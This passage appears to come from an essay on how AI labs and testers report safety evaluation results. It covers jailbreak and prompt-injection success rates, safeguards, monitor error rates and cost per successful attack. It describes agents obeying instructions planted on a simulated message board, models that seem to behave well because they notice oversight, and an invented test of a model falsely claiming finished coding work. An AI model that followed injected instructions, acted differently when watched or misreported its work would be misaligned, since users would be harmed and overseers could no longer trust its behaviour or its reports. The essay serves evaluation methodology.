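### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI and Anthropic published long system cards within two days of each other in September 2026. Both give far more than a bare percentage, but they give different things:

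| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | Multi-turn jailbreak results by number of attempts; 15 attempts per scenario on a prompt-injection benchmark | 200 attempts per scenario in coding; 15 on a prompt-injection benchmark |
| Unit | Share of messages in simulated mental-health conversations | Share of whole conversations in a self-harm test; both attempts and scenarios for adaptive attackers |
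| Size and uncertainty | 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks; percentages alone for the office tasks | Numbers of scenarios and attempts for adaptive attackers |
| Evaluation awareness | Mentions in the model's written reasoning | Also looks at the model's internal activity |
| Safeguards | Off for the challenging prompts and jailbreaks; on for the tests for under-18s | With and without extra detectors for injected instructions |

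OpenAI is fairly open about where its scenarios come from. One test gives an agent a browsing task with no internet connection, only a simulated message board full of instructions to misbehave, for example by disclosing private information. OpenAI says it "repeatedly revised" the test to bring out the bad behaviour. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none. But OpenAI doesn't say in its description which model it used while revising the test. If it was Sol, some of the gap is due to the scenario being fitted to Sol's weaknesses.

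The two cards also report attack success rates that are hard to compare fairly. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, OpenAI reports a success rate at 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 on a Gray Swan benchmark that may be nearly the same. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic's figure includes answers from an older substitute model. A fair comparison would also require knowing which models the contestants were attacking when they found these prompts.

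Even the results for a single model can look inconsistent. OpenAI's automated attacks using planted instructions succeeded against Astra in only 0.21% of cases, a fortieth of the Gray Swan figure. The two results don't conflict, because the attacks are different and OpenAI averages its rate over single queries. But a reader who saw only one result would get a very different idea of how easily outsiders can hijack the model than a reader who saw only the other.

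The results for the office tasks don't include sample sizes. With the default instructions, Astra's rate of data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. If OpenAI ran 1,000 independent tasks, the margin of error on each figure would be about 1.3 percentage points, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Without the number of tasks, readers can't check this or judge how reassuring Astra's 0.0% rate of destructive actions is.

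OpenAI doesn't give the judge's error rates next to the scores for the challenging prompts or the office tasks. It does say that the monitor that graded the 54,218 replayed coding tasks has only ever reached its highest severity level by mistake or in artificial tests of the monitor itself. Neither model triggered that level in the replay. At the next level down, a false positive rate of one in 2,000 would produce about 27 flags, which would be most of Astra's 34. People could read the 107 tasks flagged for the two models in a few days, and publishing how many were flagged correctly would help readers more than giving the failure rates to another decimal place.

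Both companies give more detail on evaluation awareness than most academic work. In Apollo Research's tests of Astra, the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The rate was 50.6% at Astra's highest setting, so awareness figures should also be reported with the effort setting.

Among the runs in its own tests that the judge graded as good behaviour, OpenAI reports how often the model seems to have behaved well because of its reasoning about oversight. These are the right runs to examine because their good results might not carry over to real use. OpenAI says testers can treat tests with a lot of such reasoning much like tests whose questions the model saw in training. It also cautions that the measure relies on interpreting the model's reasoning and can't establish cause.

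### Safeguards, thresholds and versions

A failure rate can depend entirely on whether safeguards are on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's November model on requests for help evading biological screening. All versions with production safeguards refused every request. An early version with the biological classifiers off rarely refused, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

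Reporting only the finished product's failure rate would have hidden the missing layer from outsiders, because the product showed perfect refusals before and after the repair, while the bare model's rate alone would have made the product look much more dangerous than it was. Developers should publish both rates, along with the date of the version tested.

Documents differ in whether they report results with safeguards on or off by default. OpenAI runs most of the Astra card's safety tests with safeguards off, to check the underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its November model, gives capability scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. Both choices are reasonable, but someone who copies figures from the two documents without the notes will be comparing a model without safeguards to a product with them.

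Developers less often say in advance what result would change their decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains about this in the biology tests for Mythos 5.2. Expert graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed its next risk threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but wants to know how high the number would have to be to cross it. These tests measure capability, but the complaint applies equally to failure rates. A 3% failure rate is hard to act on unless the developer has said beforehand whether 5% would have delayed the release.

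A report should also give the date of the document each figure came from. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which a configuration mistake had made wrong. It also updated some of the alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI lists such changes at the top of the card, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log. An article that quotes the original figures will stay wrong unless its author checks the card for changes and updates them.

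### A curve over attempts

For attacks, the simplest improvement on reporting a single percentage is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt against model A has a 5% chance of success, whatever the goal, while attacks on model B always succeed for a tenth of the goals and never for the rest. With one attempt per goal, the success rate is 5% for A and 10% for B, so A looks twice as safe. With ten attempts, A's rate rises to about 40% while B's stays at 10%. With a hundred, the attacker achieves almost every goal against A.

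A curve of results against the number of attempts shows what no single number could, and it lets readers choose the number of attempts that fits their own concern. OpenAI reports its multi-turn jailbreak results this way. For a budget of $n$ attempts, the model gets credit only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Curves also have drawbacks. They take many more runs, and they stop at the largest number of attempts the testers made, which may be small compared with what a determined attacker would make. An "attempt" can mean one fixed message or a long conversation in which the attacker can draw on earlier failures, so curves with the same axis labels may not be comparable. Curves are also hard to fit in a headline, which is probably why people keep quoting the failure rate after only one or a few attempts.

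### Expected cost per success

Attackers pay in money and time, so the cost of an attempt matters as much as the number. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a company that sets hacking challenges for AI models, proposes reporting the expected cost per success. Testers add up the cost of all runs, including the failed ones, and divide by the number of successes. If each run costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average, so the expected cost is

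$$\frac{c}{p}.$$

A 1% success rate sounds low, but at a dollar per run it means about $100 per success. Irregular gives two real examples from its own challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

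The model succeeded more often on the second challenge, but each success cost more than four times as much. Irregular argues that when the cost is this manageable, people should treat the challenge as practically solved.

Cost per success is a suitable measure for attackers who can try many targets, can retry, and lose little when they fail. It also shows when attacks become cheaper, which success rates do not. If a new model succeeds as often as the old one but costs a hundredth as much to run, an attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000. Developers have sometimes reported costs. Irregular notes that Anthropic gave the average cost of a trial for one hacking test in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, and that OpenAI gave average costs per success in an update to the GPT-5.2 system card.

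Irregular also acknowledges the measure's limits. State hackers attacking a well-guarded system may get only a few tries before the defenders notice, so their chance of success on those tries matters more than the price. Test environments also often lack the active defences of real systems. Finally, prices fall, and a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests also publishing the number of tokens used.

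The cost per success also depends on when the testers give up on a run. In the second challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. If no successful run cost more than $15, an attacker who abandoned every run that reached $15 would pay at most about $360 per success.

A dollar figure per success is no more precise than the success rate behind it. Irregular doesn't say how many runs produced its 4.16% success rate, which is consistent with one success in 24 runs or four in 96. Converting the 95% interval for the success rate into dollars per success gives a range of about $200 to $5,400 for one in 24, and roughly $390 to $2,500 for four in 96. Reports should therefore give the number of runs with dollar figures as well as with percentages.

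When a model never succeeds, the estimated cost per success is infinite, so Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent before stopping. By the rule of three, after $n$ independent runs costing $c$ each without a success, the expected cost per success is probably above $nc/3$, a third of the total spent. A tester who stopped after spending \$10,000 can therefore say that a success probably costs at least about \$3,300 on average, while one who stopped after \$2 can mostly rule out only average costs below about \$0.67.

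Testers should calculate the cost per success separately for each goal. In a simple model that fitted the results for Claude Opus 4.5, attempts succeed 7.5% of the time on 63% of goals and never on the others. If each attempt costs $1, the pooled cost is about $21 per success. An attacker would pay about $13 on average for each vulnerable goal and would never succeed on the rest, however much they spent.

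The measure makes no sense for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusion.

### A figure in the news

News coverage of Astra's launch reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak evaluations, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures appear to come from the card's fixed set of jailbreaks, which AI attackers wrote to get past GPT models. OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards used in production.

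ChatGPT probably helps with a much smaller share of hacking requests than the 8.5% that someone who read only the news version might assume, since most people don't write optimised jailbreaks and the product also has classifiers. The figure may be too low for a determined attacker, who can keep adjusting prompts while the test set stays fixed. The improvement from 59% is also hard to interpret because the test is biased against the older models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is good evidence that Astra didn't just memorise known attacks but doesn't correct that bias.

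The figure is also easy to confuse with Astra's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark. That rate is 8.5% too, but it is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts to hijack an agent succeeds.

A fair version would be only a little longer: "Without its production safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of AI-written hacking requests designed to get past earlier GPT models. Sol, one of those earlier models, refused 59%."

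### Rewriting a headline

In an invented example, the headline "Model deceives users 30% of the time" is based on the following test. The testers drafted 400 coding tasks that a model couldn't finish and kept the 20 in which it had claimed to be done. They ran each of these ten more times, with an AI model playing the user, and a judge flagged 60 of the 200 new runs. The testers left out the standing instructions that the product uses to discourage false reports, as OpenAI did in its real test of deception in coding.

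Suppose people labelled a sample of this model's runs and found that the judge flags 90% of false reports and 5% of honest ones. Correcting the measured rate of 30% for these errors gives $(30-5)/(90-5)$, or about 29%, so the judge adds little error here.

The small number of scenarios matters more. If the 200 runs were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs give only about as much information as 36 independent runs, and the margin grows to about 15 points. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 40 runs, and the judge flagged 12 of them (30%), the same rate as in the other runs. There is therefore no sign that stated awareness changed the result, though the model may have recognised the test without saying so.

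Chouldechova and colleagues separate three kinds of claim that headlines tend to merge. A descriptive claim covers only what happened in the test, an inferential claim extends it to a wider population, and an evaluative claim adds a judgement, such as that one system is safer than another. "The judge flagged 60 of 200 runs" is descriptive and certainly true. "The model makes false reports in roughly 15% to 45% of runs on scenarios like these 20" is an inferential claim that this test supports. The original headline is an inferential claim about all users, who were not in the test, and the word "deceives" adds a judgement about intent, which the testers didn't investigate.

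"Users" has to go because an AI model played them, and "of the time" because the testers had thrown out the 380 tasks where the model was honest. A headline that the evidence supports would be:

> AI model falsely reported finishing its work in about 30% of tests chosen to tempt it

The article underneath should then give the rest:

> Testers gave the model 20 coding tasks it could not complete, selected from 400 because it had already misreported its work on them. In 200 new runs with a simulated user, an AI judge flagged 60 false reports. Allowing for the small number of tasks, the rate on tasks like these is probably between 15% and 45%. The model ran without the product's instructions discouraging false reports. The test does not measure how often customers receive such reports.
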